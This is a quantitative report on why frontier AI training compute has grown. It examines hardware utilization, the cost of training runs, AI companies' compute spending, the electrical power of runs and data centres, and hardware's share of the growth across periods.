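Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the GB200 made training 22% faster but doubled the peak speed, so utilization fell from 34% to 21%. In a run on 6,144 GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues followed, engineers switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit alone. Useful speed hardly changed, but reported utilization (MFU) rose because it was calculated against a lower peak speed.

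A faster chip doesn't always lower utilization. At 8-bit precision, the GB200 did 2.8 times as much useful work as the H100 with a peak 2.5 times as high, so its utilization was higher. NVIDIA credits the fast links that join all 72 chips in a GB200 rack, which keep the traffic between experts off the slower network. The H100 test also used four times as many chips, which may have lowered its performance. For another sparse model, Qwen3-235B, at 16-bit precision, the GB200 did 2.3 times as much useful work as the H100, and utilization fell from 32% to 30%.

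### How much utilization can still add

Utilization rises with better software and falls as clusters grow. When Meta expanded its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the same total batch, each chip did 7% less useful work. The loss is smaller if the batch can grow with the cluster. In the 2022 tests on A100s, MFU fell only from 56% to 54% when the cluster grew from 280 chips to 2,240 and the batch grew eightfold. Shorter number formats affect utilization much more than either of these changes in cluster size, but the effect depends largely on which peak the analyst divides by.

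Utilization rose from GPT-3 to PaLM, but among runs with published figures it has not risen since 2022. Epoch AI's estimate that it grows 1.1x a year, based on 22 models, is therefore a weak basis for expecting further gains. EPRI also sees no clear trend. The frontier runs of 2025 and 2026 were much larger than Beam and MAI-Base-1, and their utilization could have been higher or lower.

Future gains are limited because useful arithmetic can't exceed 100% of the peak in the format used. Raising utilization from 35% to 60%, a little above the best result of 56% in the 2022 tests, would give a one-time 1.7x increase in compute. That equals about four and a half months of growth at 4.2x a year, or an extra 11% a year if spread over five years. EPRI's upper bound of about 2.5x assumes perfect utilization, which the H100's clock speeds alone would rule out. Raising utilization from 35% to 74%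 would increase compute by 2.1x.

Sparse models have more room to improve because they start at a lower share of peak speed. Raising Beam's whole run from 13% to 35% of peak would have multiplied its useful arithmetic by 2.7. Fewer interruptions and quicker recoveries could have provided about half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) without any increase in steady training speed.

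## What training runs cost and how much of the growth money explains

Training compute equals spending multiplied by useful FLOP per dollar, so it can grow through an increase in either. Cottier and colleagues' 2024 paper, still the main study of that spending, estimates training costs for 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten largest models by training compute when it was released.

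### How the cost study works

The researchers collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip, of which 52 were purchase prices and 90 were rental prices. They started from the price of the chip and added the rest of the server, which raised the cost by a factor of about 1.64, and then the network between servers, which raised it by another 1.23:

**acquisition cost = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23 × number of chips**

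The leaked figures for GPT-4 show how the cost of buying hardware becomes the cost of one run. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Including its share of the server raises that by a factor of 1.66, and adding the network brings it to about $30,600 per chip, so 25,000 chips cost $766 million. The study rounds its own estimate to $800 million.

The study assumes that buyers received their first A100s in August 2020, three months after the chip's release. OpenAI started training around May 2022. By then, at the study's rate of depreciation, each chip was worth $17,400, or 57% of its original cost. The 95-day run took 57 million chip-hours and used up about $36 million of the hardware's value. Electricity adds a few million dollars, bringing the total close to the published $40 million, which is a twentieth of the acquisition cost.

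The researchers estimated the cost of electricity by multiplying chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, the data centre's overhead and the industrial price of electricity. They assumed that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power and TPUs 43%. On average, electricity made up 9% of the cost of a run, the chips 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network 17%. The estimates leave out buildings, data-centre staff and interest on loans.

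The amortized estimates appear to be too low for the two models with independent cost figures. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, while the amortized estimate is $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the project's budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with an estimate of $0.8 million. Individual estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or four for GPU runs and five for TPU runs. But a constant bias would not affect the growth rate, because it would change every year's costs by the same factor.

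### How fast the cost of a run has grown

| Measure of cost | Models | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
| The same, without TPU runs | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |
| Acquisition cost | 40 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x |

The third row is a check on the first. The researchers multiplied chip-hours by what a cloud company would have charged, instead of estimating what the hardware was worth. The resulting costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate. Roughly doubling the assumed rate of depreciation, from 0.14 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, didn't significantly change the growth rate either. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 45 models, also found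 growth of 2.4x a year.

Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a higher rate, 3.5x a year, but doesn't give a sample, method or interval. At least two methods could produce that number.

Epoch AI publishes a list of 59 large models, from 2016 to Grok 4, with their training compute and estimated cost. The page still gives the growth in cost as 2.4x a year, but a line fitted to the 52 models released since 2018 rises 3.54x a year (90% interval 2.9x to 4.3x), and one fitted to all 59 rises about 2.75x.

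The other way is to divide growth in compute by growth in price-performance. With compute growing 5x a year and price-performance 1.4x to 1.5x, costs grow 3.3x to 3.6x. Epoch AI did something similar in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which used trends in compute, price-performance and run length to estimate that the acquisition cost of the largest run's hardware grows about 3x a year. If the 3.5x figure was derived the same way, it can't be used as evidence of how much of the growth came from money, because an answer is already assumed in the calculation.

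### Recent runs and the trend in cost

The table shows six runs from Epoch AI's list, with costs in 2023 dollars.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| PaLM (2022, TPUs) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini Ultra (2023, TPUs) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
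| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, cost rose 20-fold and compute 68-fold, so spending accounts for 71% of the growth. Cost grew 2.9x a year between these two runs, close to the trend for GPU runs alone.

Grok 4, at an estimated $500 million, seems to continue that trend. Growth of 3.0x a year from GPT-4's $40 million would give $510 million by July 2025, while 2.4x a year would give about $305 million. But the estimates for the two models may not be comparable. Divided by Epoch AI's figure of 246 million H100-hours, $500 million comes to about $2.03 an hour, a typical price for renting an H100. An H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000 with its server and network, so the 2024 study's method would give $0.50 to $1.00 an hour before electricity for a run that began in September 2024.

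If the $500 million for Grok 4 is in effect a rental cost, it should be compared with GPT-4's rental cost, which would be around $80 million at the study's average ratio of two to one. The cost of a run would then have grown only about 2.2x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, and spending would account for 58% of the growth in compute. The wider trend since 2018 depends less on Grok 4, since leaving it out lowers the fitted growth in cost only from 3.5x to 3.4x a year.

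### Money's share of the growth

On the main cost trend, spending accounts for 61% of the growth in compute (ln 2.4 ÷ ln 4.17). The table gives the shares for the other cost trends.

| Source of the cost trend | Growth in cost | Growth in compute | Money's share | Implied growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost, 41 models | 2.4x | 4.17x | 61% | 1.74x |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.5x | 4.17x | 64% | 1.67x |
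| Amortized cost, without TPU runs | 3.0x | 4.17x | 77% | 1.39x |
| Epoch AI's dashboard | 3.5x | 5x | 78% | 1.43x |
| Epoch AI's list, 52 models since 2018 | 3.54x | 4.78x | 81% | 1.35x |

Spending is the larger factor in every row, though its share would be 49% at the low end of the first row's interval, 2.0x a year. Only the last row uses cost and compute figures for the same models. The first three rows divide the cost trend since late 2015 by a compute trend that starts in 2018.

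### Why the first row implies too much progress in chips

Growth of 1.74x a year in FLOP per dollar is hard to explain by chip prices alone, since most estimates of price-performance growth are between 1.3x and 1.5x a year. Over six years, 1.74x a year compounds to a 28-fold gain, while 1.39x, a rate within that range, compounds to a sevenfold one. Rising utilization could explain some of the difference, but at the 1.1x a year found in model records, which is uncertain, it would raise 1.39x only to 1.53x.

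Google's chips explain part of the rest. Google didn't sell its TPUs during the study's period, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what each one cost the company. For the TPU v4, they estimated that the chip cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of equal performance would cost about $12,100, then took the geometric mean, $5,200. Their estimates are close to $5,000 for all four generations of TPU. Over roughly the same years, the price of NVIDIA's leading chip rose from $5,700 for the P100 to $15,000 for the A100, so costs rose faster for developers that bought GPUs.

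The effect on a single model can be large. By these estimates, Google got more than three times as much compute per dollar for Gemini Ultra as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If Google's chips had cost it as much as equivalent GPUs, Gemini Ultra would have cost up to $70 million, or 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is much closer to GPT-4's figure.

Some of Google's advantage is real, because the company doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin. Excluding TPU runs therefore gives a better estimate for developers that buy chips on the market, but not necessarily for the whole frontier. It also creates a mismatch in the third row of the table, where the cost trend excludes TPU runs but the compute trend includes them. The implied 1.39x a year fits the chip data well, but the fit may partly be due to chance.

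The 1.39x a year growth in chip price-performance is for 32-bit arithmetic, so it misses the gain from moving to 16-bit numbers and matrix units. In the study's list of chips, peak 16-bit speed per dollar rose 1.95x a year from the P100 to the V100, because the V100 was NVIDIA's first chip with matrix units. It rose only 1.35x a year from the V100 to the A100, and the average over both steps was 1.6x a year. A trend line that starts in 2016 includes the jump to the V100, so 1.74x a year is less implausible for the study's period than the long-run chip trend suggests, though it would still be a poor guide to later years.

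Two unusual systems also strongly affect the cost trend. In Epoch AI's list, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero cost $500,000 and $600,000 in 2017, but their listed compute is lower than that of JFT, a $20,000 image model from the same year. The compute figures apparently leave out the simulated games, while the cost figures include them. These expensive early systems make later growth in cost look slower. Removing them raises the fitted growth in cost from 2.75x to 3.0x a year and lowers the growth in FLOP per dollar from 1.65x to 1.48x a year.

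The last row of the table is probably the best guide to growth since 2018. Its 1.35x annual growth in FLOP per dollar falls within the range from chip prices, so it needs no special explanation. This row suggests that money accounted for closer to four-fifths of the growth in compute than three-fifths.

### Checking the cost trend against chips and hours

The physical factors give another estimate of cost growth:

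**growth in cost = growth in chips × growth in run length × growth in price per chip-hour**

In the records of frontier models since 2018, the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year and run length grew 1.53x, so chip-hours grew 2.6x. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI chips grows 1.0x to 1.2x a year. If the price of a chip-hour rose at the same rate, the cost of a run grew 2.6x to 3.1x a year.

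GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit the lower half of that range. GPT-3 took about 3.5 million V100-hours and cost $2 million, or $0.56 an hour. GPT-4's A100-hours cost about $0.70 each. The price of a chip-hour therefore grew about 1.08x a year, though this figure is rough because GPT-3's cost is rounded. At that rate, the cost of a run would grow 2.8x a year.

This check is also evidence against spending's share being as low as 61%. Growth in chip-hours alone accounts for 73% of the product of the three physical trends. Spending is chip-hours times the price per chip-hour, so its share can be below 73% only if that price fell. If the price rose 8% a year, spending's share would be 79%.

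The run-length trend is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year for the top five language models since 2020. At that rate, the cost of a run grows only 2.4x to 2.8x a year. This estimate also combines different samples, because the figure for growth in chips covers the top ten models of all kinds.

The growth in acquisition cost fits less well. Acquisition cost leaves out run length, so it should grow more slowly than amortized cost when runs get longer. Dividing Cottier and colleagues' 2.4x annual growth in amortized cost by 1.2x annual growth in training time gives 2.0x for acquisition cost, but they measured 2.5x. They attribute the difference to the models in each sample. With run length growing 1.53x a year, the expected figure would be only about 1.6x.

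Two large clusters suggest that 2.5x is closer to the actual growth rate. xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster that Epoch AI estimates cost $4 billion, five times as much as the hardware for GPT-4. The number of chips had quadrupled, and the cost per chip, including its share of the server and network, had risen from about $32,000 to $40,000. Acquisition cost therefore grew 2.3x a year over the 23 months between the two models.

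### What companies spend on compute

The cost of one run is a small part of what an AI company spends on computing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

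Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on compute in both 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of how much of a whole company's compute growth came from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity OpenAI used grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4x a year. If spending grew 3x a year over the same period, it accounts for nearly four-fifths of that growth, and capacity per dollar grew about 1.3x to 1.4x a year. This is close to the result for single training runs since 2018. Epoch AI estimated capacity mainly from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres, so the estimate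 does not depend on the spending figures.

Higher spending doesn't always buy proportionally more chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year as demand exceeded supply. It also reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. Paying 30% more for the same chip-hours raises spending and lowers FLOP per dollar by the same factor.

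### How the money divides

Epoch AI used press reports on Anthropic and stock-market filings by two Chinese companies to separate compute for research and development (R&D) from compute for serving users.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Staff and other costs | R&D's share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion | 60% |
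| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $134 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $120 million | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from audited accounts or formal listing documents, while Anthropic's are based on reported projections from December 2025. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's serving cost from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, and calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative.

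Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that R&D still took most of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. Revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, more than three times the total for all of 2025, so research spending must have grown very fast for the share spent on serving customers to stay so low.

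Most R&D compute doesn't go to final training runs either, but estimates of the share that does vary widely. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run would be about 45% of the total. They relied on examples such as BLOOM, where smaller versions took about 63% of the compute, and OPT-175B, whose developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. They estimate that hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million over its whole development, compared with $40 million for the final run and its electricity.

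Denain and Wu's figures for whole companies are much lower, at 10% to 23% of R&D compute. Cottier and colleagues count the experiments, failed attempts and tests behind one model, while a company's R&D compute also covers projects that never lead to a release. The estimates are also several years apart, and research methods changed in that time.

If Anthropic's final training runs took the same 10% to 23% of its R&D compute in 2025, they cost roughly $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion in total, or 6% to 14% of its compute spending. That total includes every model the company trained that year, so the largest run would have cost less.

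Staff costs are also large. Pay for researchers and engineers, including shares and options, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail. The number of listed contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. Neither the amortized cost of a run nor a company's compute bill includes staff pay, so total R&D budgets could grow at a different rate from either.

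A company's compute budget can therefore grow quickly while its largest training run does not. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would cost $100 million at Grok 4's 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

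## The electrical power that training runs draw

Training chips need electricity, and a large supply of it is hard to hide. Analysts can therefore use power draw to check estimates of the other factors, whatever developers disclose about their models or pay for their chips. This check is much weaker for most training runs, because analysts calculated their power draw from the number of chips.

### From chips to megawatts

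*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates a cluster's peak power as

**peak power = number of chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead**

A chip's rated power is the heat its cooling system must be able to remove, which is close to the most power the chip can draw for long periods. Server overhead covers the other processors, storage and network equipment. The study sets it at 2.03, based on the specifications of NVIDIA's H100 server. Facility overhead, also called power usage effectiveness (PUE), covers cooling and power conversion losses. The study puts it at 1.22 for AI data centres in 2019 and 1.10 in 2025. EPRI gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3.

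Each H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the 100,000 chips that trained Grok 3 come to 70 megawatts. Server overhead raises that to 142 megawatts, and multiplying by 1.12, the study's facility overhead for 2024, gives 159 megawatts. EPRI puts the total at about 150 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, which matches the power it reports for xAI's Memphis site. That site's power was equal to 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

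The 142 megawatts is IT power, which goes to the computing equipment, and the 159 is facility power, which also includes everything else on the site. Published figures can be either. PUE is usually averaged over a year, but the overhead is larger when the site runs at full load. For data centres with NVIDIA's GB200 systems at peak operation, Epoch AI uses overhead factors of 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the facility, which multiply to 2.44. The supercomputer study's factors for 2025 multiply to 2.23.

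All these figures are peak capacities. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated capacity on average. At that rate, Grok 3's cluster would have drawn about 105 megawatts and used about 300 gigawatt-hours over 120 days.

Owners reported the power of only 15% of the systems in the supercomputer study, and the researchers calculated the rest with a formula based on chip counts. Where they had both reported and calculated figures, the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The formula therefore seems sound, but errors in the chip counts can't be detected from the trend in calculated power.

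### How fast the power of a run has grown

EPRI finds that the power needed to train a top-ten model grew 2.1x a year over about 15 years (90% interval 2.0x to 2.3x). For top-five models, it reports growth of 2.2x a year since 2018, though that trend line includes models from as early as 2012.

Epoch AI lists estimates for individual models, some of them lower than EPRI's.

| Run | Epoch AI's estimate (megawatts) | EPRI's estimate (megawatts) |
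|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 4.8 | – |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.0 | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | 18 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 22 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | – | 3 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 110 | 150 |

The estimates for Grok 3 may differ because they assume different numbers of chips. Epoch AI's figure of 22 megawatts for Llama 3.1 405B works out to about 1,340 watts for each of the 16,384 H100s used to train it. At that rate, 110 megawatts would power about 82,000 chips, fewer than the 100,000 that xAI announced.

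The power drawn by training runs grew 2.5x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3 by Epoch AI's estimates, and 2.7x by EPRI's. From GPT-3 to Grok 3 it grew only 1.9x a year, but that rate depends on the doubtful figure that GPT-3 used 10,000 chips. If OpenAI had used 1,000 chips for longer, GPT-3 would have needed about half a megawatt, and power would have grown more than 3x a year.

A line fitted to the power draw of 47 of the large models on Epoch AI's list since 2018 rises about 2.4x a year, or 2.2x without the two models from 2025. The fit excludes a version of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM listed at 570 watts, which is enough for a single chip but far too little for the model's training compute. Power draw has therefore grown at least as fast since 2018 as EPRI's long-run rates, and may have grown slightly faster.

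Epoch AI attributes the growth mainly to the number of chips and says the power of each GPU has risen only a few percent a year. That rate holds for a list that goes back to 2011, but power per chip rose faster for the chips that trained the largest language models. Dividing each model's listed power by its number of chips gives 480 watts for GPT-3, 760 for GPT-4 and 1,340 for Llama 3.1 405B. In leading clusters, speed per chip grew 1.6x a year and energy efficiency grew 1.34x, which implies that power per chip grew about 1.19x a year.

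These rates give a rough check on cluster size:

**growth in chips = growth in power ÷ growth in power per chip**

If power grew 2.1x to 2.2x a year and power per chip grew 1.05x to 1.19x, the number of chips grew 1.8x to 2.1x a year. This adds only a little support for the view that the 1.69x growth from model records is too low, because the power figures come largely from the same database of chip counts, though for a different set of models and years.

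### Runs since Grok 3

Training Grok 4 probably drew between 150 and 300 megawatts, depending on how many chips xAI used. The company trained it at the same site as Grok 3, where capacity had doubled to about 300 megawatts by May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025, took 43 megawatts.

The highest known power draw of a training run has hardly changed since. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts this record using Epoch AI's model database. In August 2026 it was still a little over 100 megawatts, about twenty times the power drawn to train GPT-3.

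A larger run may well have taken place without a published estimate. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power, or 2,150 watts for each of its roughly 440,000 GB200s and GB300s. At that rate, the cluster of 100,000 GB200s that helped produce GPT-5.5 would need about 215 megawatts, one and a half times the IT power of Grok 3's cluster. But OpenAI hasn't said whether it used all those chips for one run.

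### How much more arithmetic each watt provides

| Hardware | Growth in energy efficiency a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 47 chips, 2010–2023 | 1.26x | 1.23x to 1.29x |
| Nine widely used AI chips | 1.40x | 1.30x to 1.60x |
| Leading clusters in 16-bit, 2019–2025 | 1.34x | 1.25x to 1.43x |

The first two rates come from EPRI and the third from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. EPRI considers 26% the more statistically reliable estimate for chips, because 47 chips give a narrower range than nine. But many of those 47 were never used to train a large model, and the chips that developers choose for training may improve faster. The cluster rate falls between the two and is more relevant to training, since it includes the servers and the building.

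Recent chips give mixed evidence on how fast efficiency is improving. NVIDIA's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 and has a rated power of 1,000 watts, against 700 for the H100, so it does about 60% more arithmetic per watt. The two chips first shipped two years apart, so efficiency rose about 26% a year, the same as the slower trend. But Google's TPU v6e is 67% more efficient than the v5e, which came out just over a year earlier.

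According to Koomey's law, the energy efficiency of computers in general grew 55% a year from 1950 to 2000 and has grown about 30% a year since. AI chips have improved at roughly the later rate, so the rapid growth in training compute did not come from unusually fast gains in energy efficiency.

Almost all of the efficiency gain in clusters came from the chips. The fall in facility overhead from 1.22 to 1.10 saved less than 2% a year, and that overhead can't fall below 1. The researchers applied the same server overhead of 2.03 to every chip, so their data can't show whether servers improved. Epoch AI's factors for GB200 systems multiply to 1.74 before facility overhead, which suggests that servers did improve, a gain that chip specifications don't include.

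### Does the power identity hold?

EPRI calculates the growth in training power as 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27x a year, dividing growth in compute by growth in run length and in efficiency. But the 4x is for frontier models, while the 1.26x is for notable models since 2010. EPRI puts growth in run length at about 1.5x a year for the top ten models since 2018. Using that figure, power grows by 4 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.90x a year, or 1.99x if the cluster efficiency rate of 1.34x replaces the 1.4x.

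The table uses compute and run-length rates from the same group of models wherever possible, with the slower and faster efficiency trends for chips.

| Models | Compute | Run length | Power, if efficiency grows 1.26x | Power, if efficiency grows 1.40x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's mixed example | 4.0x | 1.26x | 2.52x | 2.27x |
| Top ten since 2018 | 4.17x | 1.53x | 2.16x | 1.95x |
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.6x | 1.26x | 2.90x | 2.61x |
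| Top five language models since 2020 | 5.0x | 1.4x | 2.83x | 2.55x |

For the top ten, the results fall on either side of the measured 2.1x, so the identity holds about as well as such data allow. EPRI's example also comes close, but partly because its use of the higher efficiency rate offsets a run-length rate that is too low for frontier models. A close match therefore does little to show which efficiency rate is right.

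The growth rates for language models since 2020 imply that power grew faster than EPRI measured, but they fit the 2.5x to 2.7x yearly growth in power from GPT-4 to Grok 3. Power may have grown faster in those years because developers scaled up clusters more than they lengthened runs.

If power for the top ten grew 2.1x, run length 1.53x and efficiency 1.34x, power accounts for 51% of the growth in compute, longer runs for 29% and efficiency for 20%. Power had a larger share between GPT-4 and Grok 3. By EPRI's estimates, power rose 6.8-fold and run length rose 1.26-fold, from 95 to 120 days. Compute grew 19-fold, so efficiency, measured as useful arithmetic per joule, must have grown 2.2-fold. On these figures, power accounts for 65% of the growth, efficiency for 27% and run length for 8%. If Grok 3 trained for only 90 days, as Epoch AI lists, power's share stays at 65%, but efficiency's share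 rises to 37% and run length's falls to −2%.

Useful arithmetic per joule also depends on utilization, which EPRI's identity leaves out. MAI-Base-1's 8,192 GB200s would need about 21 megawatts, nearly the same as GPT-4's training run, assuming Colossus 2's 2,150 watts per chip and a facility overhead of 1.2. The GB200s' peak speed per watt is about 2.7 times that of GPT-4's A100s. But Microsoft achieved much lower utilization than leaked figures suggest for GPT-4, so its run did only about 1.4 times as much useful arithmetic per joule of capacity. Inferring MAI-Base-1's compute from power and chip specifications would therefore overestimate it almost twofold.

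### The largest sites

Power is most useful as a check on whole sites, where analysts can often estimate it without knowing which chips the site uses. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year (90% interval 1.9x to 2.7x). The last column of the table shows each site's IT power divided by its computing capacity.

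| Date | Site with the most power | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 237 | 80,000 | 2,960 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 278 | 200,000 | 1,390 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 398 | 300,000 | 1,330 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 470,000 | 1,330 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 690,000 | 1,320 |
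| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,100,000 | 860 |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | – | – |

The largest site has therefore passed one gigawatt, more than the city of San Diego's average draw of roughly 800 megawatts. Earlier growth was a little slower, with the power of leading clusters growing 2.0x a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% interval 1.6x to 2.2x), according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The two ranges overlap, so the difference is weak evidence that growth has accelerated.

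The recent growth rate is fitted to the six records up to June 2026, three of which were at New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects about 80% of power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and about 80% of opening dates to be within six months. When it varied both at random, most of the fitted rates fell between 1.5x and 2.9x a year.

Even the ranking depends on how power is defined. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak facility overhead of 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. With those defaults, Colossus 2 would rank first, needing about 1,320 megawatts in total to New Carlisle's 1,240.

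The record for computing capacity grew about 3.3x a year. Dividing that by the 2.3x annual growth in the power record gives efficiency growth of 1.43x a year, close to the 1.40x for widely used chips. But the uncertainty in the power trend alone means efficiency growth could be anywhere from 1.2x to 1.7x. The two records also often belong to different sites. In September 2024, for example, Colossus 1 had only 139 megawatts but more computing capacity than Papillion.

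Most of the improvement in the table came from changes of site and chip, first from Papillion to Colossus 1 and later from New Carlisle to Colossus 2. The individual sites don't show a steady gain of 40% a year. New Carlisle used about the same power per H100-equivalent from June 2025 to March 2026, while it more than doubled in size.

The agreement with chip trends is also partly circular, because Epoch AI derives most sites' computing capacity from their power, using models of chip type and efficiency. For a few sites, including both Colossus sites, it has good information about the chips and can calculate power from that instead. Either way, it uses an assumed efficiency to convert one figure into the other. The same problem affects Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, whose power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about 4x a year. The implied efficiency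 gain of 1.33x a year is largely an input to that calculation.

Comparing power with computing capacity can still reveal inconsistent figures. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, but its power ranking from the same month still lists the site at 946 megawatts. That works out to 630 watts per H100-equivalent, well below the 860 watts in June. At June's efficiency, the site would need about 1,290 megawatts of IT power. Either the power figure is out of date and Colossus 2 has retaken the power record as well, or the computing figure is too high.

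If the power of the largest runs had kept growing 2.2x a year from Grok 3's 150 megawatts, a leading run in November 2026 would draw about 600 megawatts. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which has 824 megawatts of IT power, could each supply that. A lack of sites with enough power therefore doesn't explain why the largest known run has fallen behind the trend.

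## How the shares of hardware and spending differ between periods

Spending accounts for roughly four-fifths of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, but for little or none of the growth before 2010. The table splits every period in the same way:

**growth in compute = growth in performance per dollar × remainder**

The remainder is mostly spending but also includes changes in utilization and errors in the other two figures. The last two rows cover all AI chips sold rather than training runs, because developers have published too little about the largest recent runs. An asterisk marks a figure based on fewer than 20 models.

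| Period | Compute, growth a year | Performance per dollar | Remainder | Hardware's share | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, notable models | 1.48x* | 1.41x to 1.57x | 0.94x to 1.05x* | 89% to 116%* | Poor: early estimates may be off by a factor of ten |
| 2010–2018, ten largest | 6.7x | 1.32x to 1.76x | 3.8x to 5.1x | 15% to 30% | Fair for compute, poor for prices |
| 2018–2023, ten largest | 4.2x | 1.35x to 1.39x | 3.0x to 3.1x | 21% to 23% | Best: dozens of models, though the trends run past 2023 |
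| March 2023–July 2025, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9x* | 1.11x to 1.78x* | 2.2x to 3.5x* | 8% to 42%* | Poor: two models, neither documented by its developer |
| Early 2023 to mid-2024, chips sold | 5.1x | 1.05x | 4.8x | 3% | Fair: sales and price estimates for 24 chips |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025, chips sold | 3.0x | 1.8x | 1.7x | 52% | Fair: the same estimates |

In the three long periods, performance per dollar grew between 1.3x and 1.8x a year. Hardware's share fell after 2010 mainly because spending started growing much faster, not because chips improved more slowly. If performance per dollar had grown 1.4x a year throughout, hardware's share would still have dropped from 86% before 2010 to 18% between 2010 and 2018, and then risen to 23%.

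### Before 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a trend to 19 notable systems from 1952 to 2010. It found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months, or grew 1.48x a year (95% interval 1.3x to 1.6x). An addendum to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that it doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, or grew 1.4x a year.

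Computers improved about as fast as training compute grew. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 1.41x a year. Nordhaus documented a trillionfold fall in the cost of computation between 1945 and 2006, which is an improvement of at least 1.57x a year. The first rate implies that spending on a typical training run rose about 4.5% a year, and the second implies that it fell about 6% a year.

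The data are too imprecise to show which is right. For these old systems, OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of ten, and a tenfold error at one end of a 58-year trend changes the growth rate by 4% a year. But even if spending grew 4.5% a year, it would have risen only 13-fold over the whole period, while compute on the trend line rose almost seven-billion-fold.

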